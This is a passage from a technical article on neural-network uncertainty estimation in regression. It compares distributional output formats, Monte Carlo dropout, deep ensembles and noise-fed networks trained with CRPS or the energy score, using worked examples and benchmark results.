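| Mixture of Gaussians | A mean, variance and weight for each component | Skew and several peaks | Someone must choose the number of components; a component's variance can collapse |
| Quantiles | Outcome values at fixed probability levels | Skew, several peaks and exact repeated values | No direct density; no information beyond the outermost levels |
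| Bins | A probability for each interval of outcomes | Skew and several peaks | No detail within a bin; the tails need an extra assumption |

The **Student-t** distribution resembles a Gaussian but gives more probability to extreme outcomes. With three degrees of freedom, it puts 2.8 percent of its probability more than four scale units from the center, while a Gaussian puts 0.006 percent more than four standard deviations away. One outlier therefore adds less to the loss and doesn't force the network to widen the whole distribution. In the UCI tests by Seitzer and colleagues, a Student-t network was best or tied on log-likelihood for 10 of the 12 datasets, compared with 5 for β-NLL with β = 0.5. Its means were somewhat less accurate, ranking best or tied on 5 datasets compared with 7 for β-NLL. On the robot-arm task, it also had the higher log-likelihood (30.4 against 24.7) but the larger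 error (0.00117 against 0.00096).

**Mixtures of Gaussians.** Bishop's mixture density network, from 1994, outputs several Gaussians and a weight for each:

p(y | x) = π₁ N(y; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + π_K N(y; μ_K, σ_K²)

A softmax produces the weights π. If the outcome is −1 or +1 with equal probability, two components with means −1 and +1, weights of one half and standard deviations of 0.1 describe it well. By the law of total variance, the mixture's variance is 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance would have its peak at 0, which never occurs. The collapse described above is still possible, because a component can center on a single training point and shrink around it.

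**Quantiles.** The α-quantile is the value that the outcome stays below with probability α. Networks learn it with the pinball loss, which for a predicted quantile q is

α (y − q) if y is at least q, and (1 − α)(q − y) if y is below q

Under the pinball loss for the 90 percent quantile, a prediction that is 10 too low has a loss of 9, and one that is 10 too high has a loss of 1. A small increase in the predicted α-quantile q lowers the loss at rate α for outcomes above q and raises it at rate 1 − α for outcomes below q. These effects balance when a share α of the outcomes lies below q. The 95 percent quantile is 10 mm for the drizzle day and 100 mm for the storm day, so this quantile alone distinguishes the two days. Averaging the pinball loss over all levels and doubling it gives the CRPS.

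When a network predicts quantiles separately, they can cross. It might predict 31 mm for the 60 percent quantile and 30 mm for the 61 percent quantile, which is impossible because a higher quantile can't have a lower value. *TabICLv2* (2026) describes a model that predicts 999 quantiles, at levels from 0.001 to 0.999, and has to correct such crossings afterwards. The corrected quantiles don't provide a density directly, so a further step turns them into a full distribution.

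**Bins.** A developer can also turn regression into classification by dividing the range of outcomes into bins and using a softmax to give each bin a probability. Dividing this probability by the bin's width gives the density, so a 20 mm bin with a probability of 0.1 has a density of 0.005 per millimeter. If 50 mm is a bin edge, the town that fears a flood can find the probability of exceeding 50 mm by adding up the probabilities of the bins above it. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct bin. It ignores the order of the bins, so the loss is the same whether the remaining probability is in a neighboring bin or a distant one.

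### Tabular foundation models

Bins and quantiles have become the standard outputs of tabular foundation models. Developers train these networks in advance on a large number of datasets, many of them synthetic. The network then takes a new dataset's training examples and the case to predict as input, and normally makes the prediction without changing its weights. TabPFN models output bins, while TabICLv2 outputs quantiles.

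*Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression* (Izbicki and Rodrigues, 2026) compares two versions of TabPFN and one of TabICL with older methods on 39 real datasets. Its main measure is a proper scoring rule for densities, which takes the integral of the squared predicted density and subtracts twice the predicted density at the observed outcome. A foundation model had the best score on 82 percent of the datasets with 50 examples, on 92 percent with 1,000, and on 12 of the 16 datasets large enough to provide 20,000.

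Pretraining seems to matter more for this success than the output format. CatMLP, an ordinary network in the same comparison, also outputs bins but learns each dataset from scratch. With 1,000 examples, its average rank was 9.1, compared with 2.3 for TabPFN-2.5. With 20,000 examples, it tied at 5.8 with the mixture density network, so bins alone did no better there than the mixtures Bishop proposed in 1994.

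In a larger test, the methods estimated galaxies' redshifts, which are related to their distances, from their brightness in five color bands. TabPFN with 50,000 galaxies had a better density score than every other method, including those trained on all 500,000. It took about 39 seconds on a graphics processor, while the strongest older competitor took about 19 minutes on an ordinary processor.

The foundation models did less well on calibration. Izbicki and Rodrigues checked whether outcomes fell below each predicted quantile as often as they should. With 50 examples, the TabPFN models were among the best calibrated, but with 5,000 or more they ranked only seventh to ninth, and the mixture density network was usually first. The foundation models also had trouble with outcomes that take only a few typical values. On one such dataset, of Black Friday purchases, CatMLP still beat TabPFN-2.5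 with 20,000 examples. Both TabPFN versions also ran out of memory on a dataset with 384 input columns and 20,000 examples.

### Choosing between bins and quantiles

The choice of score can favor one format. In the same benchmark, TabICL had an average rank of 1.7 on CRPS with 20,000 examples, the best of all methods, but only 4.3 on log-likelihood. Izbicki and Rodrigues think the likely reason is the conversion from quantiles to a density. CRPS can be calculated directly from quantiles, but log-likelihood needs a density, and differentiating the quantile curve to get one introduces roughness.

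Newer models don't settle whether binned or quantile outputs work better. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the developers' own report, ranks their binned model first on pinball loss, ahead of TabICLv2, even though TabICLv2 predicts quantiles directly. The test covered only levels from 0.1 to 0.9, so it gives little evidence about extreme outcomes. *ScoringBench* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compared models on 101 datasets. The top two on CRPS were practically tied: ExaOneTabular, which outputs quantiles, had a mean rank of 8.72, and TabPFN-3, which outputs bins, had 8.73.

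The leading group in that comparison was significantly better than a version of XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, that outputs the parameters of a Gaussian. Part of this lead may come from the limit of 2,400 examples that Landsgesell and colleagues set for each training set. They acknowledge that this limit may favor pretrained models, because it keeps conventional methods from benefiting from larger datasets.

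Both formats can also be trained further with a different loss. In a separate study, Landsgesell and colleagues fine-tuned a TabPFN model with various proper scoring rules. Contrary to their expectation, the version trained with a given rule was often not the best on that rule. A version trained with a rule less sensitive to large errors than CRPS was among the best on every score in a family that includes CRPS. Fine-tuning on squared error improved the root mean squared error by only about 1 percent and made some of the density scores worse. The study also illustrates the benefit of a flexible output. On synthetic data with two separate bands of outcomes, the binned forecast of TabPFN-2.5 reproduced both bands, while the conditional mean ran through the empty space between them.

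### Time-series forecasts

Forecasters of time series such as electricity demand also use pretrained models and score their quantiles with a weighted form of the pinball loss. *Chronos-2* (2025) reports that its model beat the previous leaders, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, on both this loss and a measure of point accuracy on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks. *Chronos-2* (2026) reports a skill score, which measures improvement over a simple baseline, of 51.4 percent for the model's quantile forecasts. The earlier Chronos-Bolt scored 42.6 percent. For point forecasts, Chronos-2 scored 30.2 percent and Chronos-Bolt scored 19.2 percent.

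On a second benchmark, the lead over TiRex was smaller (46.6 against 41.7 percent), and the 95 percent confidence intervals overlapped widely. The models in these tests differ in training data and architecture as well as in output, so the results show that pretrained models can produce good quantile forecasts, but not that quantiles are the best format. The developers kept the test portions of GIFT-Eval out of the pretraining data but included some of its training portions.

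## Second view: random weights show what the network does not know

A mean-variance network has a single set of weights. Training it again from a different random start gives different weights and somewhat different predictions, although both versions may fit the training data equally well. The data can't show which of the many well-fitting networks is right, so supporters of the second view average the predictions of many networks and treat the disagreement among them as a measure of model uncertainty.

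### Averaging over weights

Bayesian inference makes this idea exact. It starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the weights before anyone has seen the data. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior probability of each weight setting by the probability that this setting gives to the training data D. After rescaling, the result is the posterior distribution, p(W | D). Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, give the predictive distribution that follows from it:

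p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

Each weight setting W has its own predictive distribution for the outcome, and the integral averages these distributions, with more probable settings counting for more.

Suppose the prices of the four larger flats come from a Gaussian with a known variance of 720 and an unknown mean, and that the prior is too vague to matter. The posterior for the mean is then a Gaussian centered on 280 with a variance of 720 / 4 = 180. The price of the next flat has a variance of 720 + 180 = 900, where 720 is data noise and 180 is model uncertainty. With 400 sales instead of four, the model uncertainty would be only 1.8, while the data noise would still be 720.

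No one can compute the posterior exactly for a deep network. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods draw samples from it and can in theory converge to the right answer, but Müller and colleagues consider them too slow for deep learning. Variational inference is faster because it fits a simpler distribution as closely as possible to the posterior and uses that instead. Early versions for neural networks stored a mean and a spread for every weight, which doubled the number of parameters.

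### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of a network's units at every step to reduce overfitting. Developers normally turn it off once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on, which gives the following algorithm:

1. Train the network with dropout and weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights.
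2. For a new input, switch off each unit with a probability equal to the dropout rate, and compute the output.
3. Repeat this with fresh random choices until there are T outputs, f₁ to f_T.
4. Use their mean, f̄, as the point prediction.
5. Compute the variance of the outputs and add a noise term, 1/τ.

The predicted variance is therefore

Var(y | x) ≈ 1/τ + (1/T) Σ (f_t − f̄)²

The noise term is easy to overlook. Each pass gives one possible value for the mean outcome, so a histogram of these values shows possible means, not the scatter of outcomes around them. To get a distribution of outcomes, the user has to center a Gaussian with variance 1/τ on each value.

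In the theory, the noise term follows from the training settings. With dropout rate r, N training examples and weight decay λ, Gal and Ghahramani derive

τ = (1 − r) l² / (2Nλ)

where l is a length scale that expresses how quickly the user expects the function to vary. In their experiments, they searched for the τ that gave the best log-likelihood on validation data. Both routes lead to one value for all inputs, although the network can instead learn a separate noise variance for each input, as in the first view.

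On ten standard regression datasets, Monte Carlo dropout had a higher average log-likelihood than two earlier Bayesian approximations. But the spread of the passes contributed only part of this. On the Boston housing data, the average was −2.46 with dropout and −2.59 when Gal and Ghahramani repeated the experiment with a dropout rate of zero. At that rate all passes are identical, so the distribution's width comes only from the fixed noise term. The stronger of the two earlier methods scored −2.57, hardly better than the network without dropout.

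### The variational argument

The justification for calling this procedure Bayesian comes from variational inference. Dropout defines a distribution q(W) over weights: each weight matrix is a learned matrix in which some columns, chosen at random, are set to zero. The aim is to bring q close to the posterior, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. This divergence can't be computed directly because the posterior is unknown, but it satisfies the identity

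log p(D) = KL(q ‖ posterior) + { E_q[log p(D | W)] − KL(q ‖ prior) }

The left side doesn't depend on q, so maximizing the expression in braces minimizes the divergence from the posterior. That expression contains only the data, the prior and q.

If the outcomes have Gaussian noise around the network's output, the first term in braces is the negative squared error averaged over random dropout passes, up to constants. Training estimates this average with one random pass per example. Gal and Ghahramani approximate the second term with weight decay. So ordinary dropout training approximately maximizes the whole expression, and each run of the trained network with dropout uses weights drawn from q.

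The argument is weakest at the second term, the divergence between the dropout distribution and the prior. Dropout allows only a finite number of weight settings, and a Gaussian prior gives these a total probability of zero, so the divergence is infinite. Gal and Ghahramani avoid this by replacing the exact values with Gaussians that have a standard deviation of about 10⁻³³. The infinite part then becomes a large constant that doesn't affect training. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018) discusses such pitfalls and proposes a different measure of divergence. Even if one accepts the approximation, it shows only that training optimizes for the dropout distribution closest to the posterior, which may still be far from it.

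Researchers have extended the argument to other random elements. Teye, Azizpour and Smith (2018), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation for Batch Normalized Deep Networks*, use batch normalization, which rescales each unit's input using the mean and variance of the current training batch. Drawing a new batch for each pass makes the output vary, and they too add 1/τ to the variance across passes. Müller and colleagues skip blocks of layers at random and report slightly better calibration on object-detection models than with Monte Carlo dropout. They acknowledge that the KL term is ill-posed for their method and call the usual training loss a practical proxy.

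### How many passes are enough

The variance of a finite number of passes is only an estimate of the variance that infinitely many would have. Pim and Pryer (2026), in *Multi-Level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification*, give the variance of this estimate as

(1/T) [ μ₄ − μ₂² (T − 3)/(T − 1) ]

where μ₂ is the true variance of the passes and μ₄ is their average fourth-power distance from the mean. For Gaussian passes with variance σ², μ₄ is 3σ⁴ and the formula simplifies to 2σ⁴/(T − 1). The standard error, as a share of the true variance, is therefore the square root of 2/(T − 1).

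| Passes | Standard error of the variance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 47% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 4.5% |

With 50 passes and a true variance of 4, the estimate will typically fall between 3.2 and 4.8. If the passes' outputs have heavier tails than a Gaussian, μ₄ is larger and so is the error. More passes give a more precise estimate of the spread, but they don't help if the spread is a poor measure of uncertainty.

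Common choices lie in the middle of the table. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes 50 passes as a reliable compromise between quality and computation, and the benchmark in *probly* (2026) uses 100. *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis* (2026), which classified brain tumors, tried 10 to 100 passes and treated the number as sufficient once the average uncertainty hardly changed. But averages over many patients stabilize after fewer passes than the estimate for one patient, so this test can lead to too few passes for individual decisions.

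Pim and Pryer try to reduce the computation by combining estimates from different numbers of passes. They start with many estimates that each use a few passes. Then they add corrections, each of which is the difference between an estimate with more passes and one with fewer. Both estimates in a correction use the same random dropout choices, so much of their random error cancels. On test problems from scientific computing, they report less sampling error than with ordinary Monte Carlo dropout for the same amount of computation.

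Such reductions in computation have a limit. When independent passes all require the same computation, no weighted average of their outputs estimates the mean more precisely than the plain average. Any gain for the mean must come from comparison with a less efficient grouping of the passes, or from how their computation is counted. Gal and Ghahramani point to the simpler remedy of running the passes at the same time, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that some methods that require more computation to train reach comparable quality with fewer samples.

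### Squared error penalizes the spread of passes

A more basic question is whether training gives the passes the right spread. Let f_z be the output for one random choice z of active units, and let f̄ be the average over all such choices. Write the error as

f_z − y = (f_z − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring this and averaging over z, as in the earlier split around the conditional mean, leaves

E_z[(f_z − y)²] = (f̄ − y)² + Var_z(f_z)

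The average squared error of the passes equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. Averaging over the outcomes at this input as well, with m again the conditional mean, gives

expected loss = (f̄ − m)² + Var(y | x) + Var_z(f_z)

The scatter of the outcomes and the scatter of the forward passes are separate terms in the loss, and no term measures how closely they match. Reducing the scatter of the passes lowers the loss as long as their mean does not get worse.

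On a storm day, when there is a 10 percent chance of 100 mm of rain, a network that always outputs 10 has an expected squared error of 900. Suppose another network's passes reproduced the true distribution exactly, with 100 mm in one pass out of ten and 0 in the others. Their mean would also be 10, but their variance of 900 would double the expected squared error to 1,800.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a version of this result for Gaussian predictions. If a random prediction and a random target are independent, squared error is lowest when the prediction has the target's mean and zero variance. (The first author is Ian Osband, not the Kent Osband who wrote the 1985 work on elicitability.)

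A dropout network usually can't reach zero variance, because switching off units changes its output unless their weights are zero. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) notes that with a fixed dropout rate, a network can lower its model uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which worsens its fit to the data. The spread that remains after training is a compromise between lowering the variance and fitting the data.

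### One linear unit

The smallest possible example has one weight, w = 2, one input, x = 3, and a dropout rate of 0.1. Most software divides the output of an active unit by the probability of keeping it, here 0.9, so that the average stays the same. The output is then 6 / 0.9 = 6.67 in 90 percent of passes and 0 in the other 10 percent. The mean is 6, and the variance is

0.9 × 6.67² + 0.1 × 0² − 6² = 40 − 36 = 4

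In general, the variance is w²x² r / (1 − r). The formula contains neither the number of training examples nor the noise in the outcomes. The table compares this variance with the Bayesian variance for the mean outcome, assuming that every training input is 3 and the prior is vague.

| Training examples | Variance of the outcomes | Variance of the dropout passes | Bayesian variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
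| 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 4 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 4 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 | 0.01 |

The comparison assumes a weight of 2 in every row, which is realistic. When the unit is off, the output is 0 whatever the weight, so training affects only the passes in which the unit is on. Without weight decay, the best output for those passes is the average outcome. If the outcomes average 6.67, training therefore gives a weight of 2 in all four cases.

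The noise term can correct the total variance in only some of these cases. If the outcomes have a variance of 100, setting 1/τ to about 96 gives roughly the right total. If their variance is 1, the variance across passes is already too large, and the noise term can only add to it.

Osband and colleagues analyze the same kind of model with d units. With a dropout rate r and no rescaling, the standard deviation across passes is the mean times the square root of r / (d(1 − r)). For 100 units and a rate of 0.1, this is 3.3 percent of the mean, or 0.2 for a prediction of 6. The spread is much smaller than with one unit, but it depends on the number of units the developers chose, and any two datasets with the same average outcome give the same spread. In a nonlinear network, the spread can vary between inputs in more complicated ways and may be larger where errors are larger, but squared-error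 training doesn't require it to match the errors.

### The objection about sample size

Osband and colleagues prove a more general result for any network with a fixed dropout rate. Duplicating every training example doesn't change the average loss for any weight setting, so the best weights and the spread of the passes stay the same. A Bayesian calculation that counted the copies as new observations would become more certain. They call the result "somewhat contrived", but a similar problem occurs with real data. A larger sample from the same population has nearly the same average loss as a smaller one, so it leads to nearly the same weights.

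The result also assumes that the penalty on the weights (weight decay) is fixed. In Gal and Ghahramani's theory, it weakens as the number of examples grows. For the single linear unit, this makes the problem slightly worse, because weaker decay allows a larger weight, which increases the spread of the passes.

Osband and colleagues work on reinforcement learning, where a program learns from the rewards of its own actions and this problem affects its decisions. If the program must choose between two slot machines, one with a slightly higher chance of a payout, a common strategy called Thompson sampling draws one random prediction for each machine and plays the one with the higher prediction. With a suitable posterior, wrong choices become rare as evidence accumulates, but a fixed dropout rate always leaves the same minimum chance of switching off all the units for the better machine, so the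 losses keep growing in proportion to the number of plays. In a separate regression test with a small nonlinear network, the dropout spread also failed to narrow as data increased, while the spread of an ensemble trained on resampled data narrowed.

### Tuning or learning the dropout rate

Defenders of Monte Carlo dropout reply that the dropout rate should depend on the data. Gal and colleagues agree that the rate must approach zero as the amount of data grows without limit. Developers can try several rates and keep the one with the best validation log-likelihood, but this takes a lot of computation for large networks, especially if each layer needs its own rate.

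*Concrete Dropout* makes the dropout rate adjustable by gradient descent. An ordinary dropout mask contains only zeros and ones, so it has no usable derivative with respect to the rate. Gal and colleagues replace it with a smooth function whose values lie between 0 and 1, mostly close to one or the other. They also add a term from the variational argument that pushes the rate towards 0.5. This term has more influence in larger networks and less when there are more examples, so with more data the accuracy of the passes matters more and the rate falls.

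They tested this on data from the line y = 2x + 8 with noise of standard deviation 1, using a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. As the number of examples rose from 10 to 10,000, the estimated model uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value of 1. The learned dropout rates fell from nearly 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. This is evidence against the claim that dropout can't respond to sample size, but it doesn't show that the uncertainty changes by the right amount. Osband and colleagues point out that the method has no guarantee of how closely or how fast it approaches exact Bayesian inference.

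More recent evidence also suggests that tuning helps. In *Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification*, Asgharnezhad, Shamsi and colleagues (2025) used search algorithms to choose the dropout rate and other settings for classifiers, together with a loss that accounts for uncertainty. On one synthetic dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 9.5 to 4.5 percentage points with one search algorithm but only to 8.2 with another. The datasets were mostly small, and none of the tests involved regression.

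Fixed rates are still in use. The *probly* benchmark sets the rate to 0.5, and the glioma study compared rates from 0.2 to 0.6. When developers tune the rate and the noise term on validation data, errors on those data determine the width of the predictive distribution. The distribution may be useful, but its accuracy then depends as much on this tuning as on the Bayesian argument.

### Deep ensembles

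In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) argue that any sensible approximation to the posterior must depend on the training data. If the dropout rate isn't tuned to the data, they think the dropout passes are more plausibly seen as an ensemble of networks that share weights. They propose training several separate networks instead, five by default.

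Each network outputs a mean and a variance and learns them with the Gaussian loss from the first view. All of them train on the full dataset, but they start from different random weights and receive the examples in a different order. A traditional alternative is to give each network a random resample of the data. This made the results worse in their experiments, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63 percent of the distinct examples. The combined prediction gives each network's Gaussian equal weight. If network k predicts mean μ_k and variance σ_k², the total variance is

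total variance = average of the σ_k² + variance of the μ_k

This is the law of total variance again, with the choice of network in place of the input. The first part estimates data noise, and the second measures how much the means differ, which represents model uncertainty. The table shows invented predictions for a flat of a familiar size and for one larger than any in the training data.

| Floor area | Means from five networks | Average predicted variance | Variance of the means | Total variance |
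|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 m² | 270, 275, 280, 285, 290 | 720 | 50 | 770 |
| 200 m² | 400, 420, 440, 460, 480 | 900 | 800 | 1,700 |

More data on sales of 120 m² flats would reduce the variance from disagreement (50) but not the variance from noise (720). For the 200 m² flat, nearly half of the variance comes from disagreement, so more data on sales of large flats would reduce the total variance much more.

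An ensemble of ordinary point predictors has only the second part, the disagreement between networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared the two designs on 20 points from a cubic curve with added noise, and found that the spread of networks trained on squared error captured uncertainty less well than a learned variance. This is because the identity for random passes also applies to a set of networks. Their average squared error includes their disagreement, so training reduces that disagreement at the training inputs. Separate networks can agree completely, unlike passes with a fixed dropout rate. Disagreement should shrink in this way when it represents model uncertainty, but the networks need a separate output to represent data noise.

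Some ensembles are exactly Bayesian, although Lakshminarayanan and colleagues present their method as an alternative to Bayesian networks. Osband and colleagues prove this for linear models with Gaussian noise. In these models, an ensemble member is a sample from the posterior if it trains on outcomes with fresh noise added and a penalty pulls its weights towards a random draw from the prior. With the four larger flats and a vague prior, each member would add noise of variance 720 to every price and take the average. These averages have a variance of 720 / 4 = 180, which matches the exact calculation.

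Deep ensembles leave out both ingredients and rely on random starting weights to make the networks differ, which may not be enough. In an example with 11 training points, Osband and colleagues found that such networks fitted the data exactly and made nearly the same predictions everywhere. Their own version adds a different random network, fixed throughout training, to each member of the ensemble.

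Training five networks takes about five times as much computation as training one. Each prediction then takes five runs, far fewer than the 50 or 100 common with Monte Carlo dropout. The formula for sampling error also applies here. If the five networks' means are Gaussian, the standard error of their variance is about 71 percent of the true variance. Dividing by five instead of four, as the split above does, also makes the estimate 20 percent too low on average. The networks' disagreement on a single input is therefore a rough estimate, even when the average over many inputs is informative.

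## Third view: feed in noise and train the samples to match the outcomes

Repeated passes of the same input through a dropout network give different outputs, but squared error penalizes this variation whether or not the real outcomes vary too. Supporters of the third view keep the random passes but change the loss. They feed random numbers into the network along with the input and train it so that the outputs of repeated passes have the same distribution as the real outcomes.

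The output is then g(x, z), where x is the input and z is the noise, which takes new random values in every pass while the weights stay the same. If z is a single number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, a suitable function for the storm day, with its 10 percent chance of 100 mm of rain, outputs 0 when z is below 0.9 and 100 when it is above. Chai, Fan and Gu (2026) point out in *Neural Generative Distributional Regression* that such a function exists for any continuous conditional distribution, so developers don't have to choose between a Gaussian, a mixture and a set of bins. With one noise value, the network in effect learns the quantiles of the outcome, and z is the probability level.

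A training step has four parts:

1. Take a training example with input x and outcome y.
2. Draw n values of the noise and compute an output for each.
3. Compare the whole set of outputs with y, using a loss that also depends on the distances between the outputs.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent through all n passes at once.

Each example supplies only one outcome, but the network can learn a distribution because similar inputs have different outcomes. *Distribution-Free Data Uncertainty for Neural Network Regression* (Kelen, Jung et al., 2025) notes that this relies on the same smoothness assumption as ordinary regression, that nearby inputs behave alike.

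### A loss that rewards the right spread

The usual loss is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. For a predictive distribution P and an outcome y, it is

CRPS(P, y) = E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

where Y and Y′ are two independent samples from P. The first term is the average distance from the samples to the outcome. The second is half the average distance between two samples, and its minus sign rewards spread. For a point prediction the second term is zero, so the CRPS equals the absolute error.

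Suppose again that the outcome is −1 or +1 with equal probability. The table compares the true distribution with a point prediction of 0.

| Forecast | Average distance to the outcome | Half the average distance between samples | Expected CRPS | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1, equally likely | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Squared error gives the point prediction the better score, while the CRPS gives it to the true distribution. The true distribution also has the better CRPS on a storm day, at 18 − 9 = 9 compared with 10 for always predicting 0.

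To see why the two terms balance at the right spread, suppose a sample has the value v, with a share G of the outcomes and a share F of the other samples below it. The first term pulls the sample down for outcomes below v and up for outcomes above v, so the net downward pull is G − (1 − G) = 2G − 1. The second term pushes the sample away from the other samples, so the net upward push is 2F − 1. These cancel when F = G. If F = G at every value v, the samples and the outcomes have the same distribution.

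For any other forecast, the expected CRPS exceeds its minimum by the squared difference between F and G, added up over all values of v. Chai and colleagues base their theory on this identity. On the storm day, a forecast of exactly 0 puts all its samples at or below every value between 0 and 100 mm, while the true share is 0.9. The squared difference is 0.01, which adds up to 1 over 100 mm, the gap between the scores of 10 and 9.

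### Correcting the loss for a small number of samples

Training has to estimate both averages from n samples, ŷ₁ to ŷ_n. The obvious estimate is

(1/n) Σ |ŷ_i − y| − (1/(2n²)) Σ Σ |ŷ_i − ŷ_j|

The double sum has n² terms, but n of them are the distance from a sample to itself, which is zero. On average, the estimated reward for spread is therefore (n − 1)/n of its correct value. Dividing by 2n(n − 1) instead of 2n² corrects this.

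With two samples, the uncorrected formula halves the reward. The true distribution for the storm day then has an expected loss of 18 − 4.5 = 13.5, while a network that always outputs 0 still has a loss of 10, so training would remove the storms from the forecast.

The size of the error for any n follows from the balance of pull and push. The push is now only (n − 1)/n of its proper strength, so it equals the pull when 2G − 1 = (2F − 1)(n − 1)/n. At the highest sample, F = 1, so G = 1 − 1/(2n). A fully flexible network would place no samples above that quantile of the outcomes or below the 1/(2n) quantile.

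| Samples per training step | Range of outcomes that the samples cover without the correction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25th to 75th percentile |
| 10 | 5th to 95th percentile |
| 100 | 0.5th to 99.5th percentile |

Kelen and colleagues correctly observe that the uncorrected formula underestimates the spread of the samples, but they call the resulting model "underconfident". The derivation shows that it is overconfident, because the loss rewards spread too little, so the trained network's samples lie too close together and the forecast is too narrow.

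The uncorrected formula still gives the exact CRPS of a forecast that consists only of those n values. It causes problems in training because the n values are then a sample from the network's predictive distribution.

With two samples, the corrected loss is zero if the outcome lies between them, and otherwise it is the distance from the outcome to the nearer sample. A very wide distribution still gives a high average loss, because the two passes are independent and their samples often land on the same side of the outcome. Even the nearer sample is then far away.

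Comparing all pairs takes on the order of n² steps. Kelen and colleagues derive an equivalent form of the corrected loss that only needs the samples in sorted order, which takes about n log n steps.

### Outcomes with several parts

Many predictions consist of several numbers, such as rainfall in two neighboring towns. The energy score extends the CRPS to such cases by replacing the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between two vectors:

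ES(P, y) = E‖Y − y‖ − ½ E‖Y − Y′‖

Suppose each town is either dry (−1) or wet (+1), and the weather is always the same in both. Two forecasts give each town an even chance of rain. The first correctly gives both towns the same weather in every sample, while the second treats them as independent, so half its samples show rain in only one town. The average CRPS for each town is 0.5 under both forecasts. The energy score is 0.71 for the correct forecast and 0.85 for the independent one, because it also measures how well a forecast captures the connection between the towns.

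The score also remains strictly proper if the distances are raised to a power between 0 and 2, but not if the power is exactly 2. The first term then equals the squared error of the mean plus the variance of the samples, and the second term subtracts that variance. This leaves only the squared error of the mean, so the spread of the samples doesn't affect the score.

### From hand poses to general regression

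In *DISCO Nets*, Bouchacourt, Kumar and Nowozin (2016) trained a network of this kind to estimate the position of a hand from a depth image, in which some fingers are often hidden. The network processes the image through several layers, appends 200 random numbers to the result, and uses the remaining layers to turn both into the three-dimensional positions of 14 joints. The loss is the average distance from the samples to the outcome minus γ times the average distance between samples. With γ = ½, this loss is the energy score, already corrected for the finite number of samples.

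The comparison on 8,252 test images separates the effect of the noise from the effect of the reward for spread. The baseline is an ordinary network to which Bouchacourt and colleagues added Gaussian noise after training. Its row shows the best result for each measure among three noise levels.

| Model | Energy score (mm, lower is better) | Average joint error (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with noise added afterwards | 96.3 | 25.2 |
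| Noise as input, no reward for spread (γ = 0) | 92.9 | 21.6 |
| Noise as input, γ = ¼ | 89.9 | 21.2 |
| Noise as input, γ = ½ | 83.8 | 20.9 |

The joint error improved mostly with the noise input alone, while rewarding spread produced most of the gain in the energy score. The samples spread out over the hidden fingertips and stayed close together when the whole hand was visible. A more specialized hand-pose system had a lower joint error, 16.0 mm, but gave only point predictions.

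The method did not become as popular as Monte Carlo dropout. Kanazawa and Gupta (2022), in *Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification with a Single Deterministic Neural Network*, suggest several reasons, including that such networks are hard to train and that no one had tested them on tabular data. They replaced the long noise vector with a single random number, which an extra layer expands into 128 values before the network combines them with the input. On ten tabular datasets, they found the method competitive with or better than standard ones.

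A related design needs no noise. *Estimating Regression Predictive Distributions with Sample Networks* (Harakeh, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a network with a fixed number of outputs, for example 100, trained together on the energy score. A single pass then produces all the samples. But each output is a separate function of the input, and some can fit outliers. This happened when Harakeh and colleagues added 20 outliers to 500 ordinary training points, and they needed an extra penalty on the shape of the distribution to prevent it.

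Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, turned the noise-fed design into a general regression method with software for R and Python. They prove that if the network can represent the true conditional distribution, minimizing the expected energy loss recovers it for inputs within the range of the training data. The proof assumes unlimited data and exact minimization, so it doesn't show how close a trained network comes to the true distribution. They also argue that, under further assumptions, the method can help beyond the training range. Users can estimate the mean, the median or any other quantile from the same set of samples.

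### The benchmark by Kelen and colleagues

Kelen and colleagues developed their method independently of DISCO Nets and tested it on nine of the standard UCI datasets. The first part of their network processes each input once. Only the second part receives noise, and it runs 100 times per example during training and 1,000 times during evaluation. In larger networks, most of the computation is in the first part, so the repeated runs add a roughly constant amount of computation.

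Their best version gives each sample a weight as well as a value. For the storm day, such a network could output 100 mm with a weight of 0.2 in half its passes, and 0 mm with a weight of 1.8 in the other half. The weighted share of storms is still 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but half the training passes now produce a storm.

The table gives the average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better. The ensemble is the five-network design by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. The Bayesian mixture network combines Bishop's design with random weights. The last column pools the samples of five noise-fed networks.

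| Dataset | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble | Mixture network | Bayesian mixture network | One noise-fed network | Five noise-fed networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 2.40 | 2.44 | 2.52 | 2.36 | 2.40 | 2.32 |
| Concrete | 2.94 | 2.97 | 3.13 | 2.99 | 3.09 | 2.95 |
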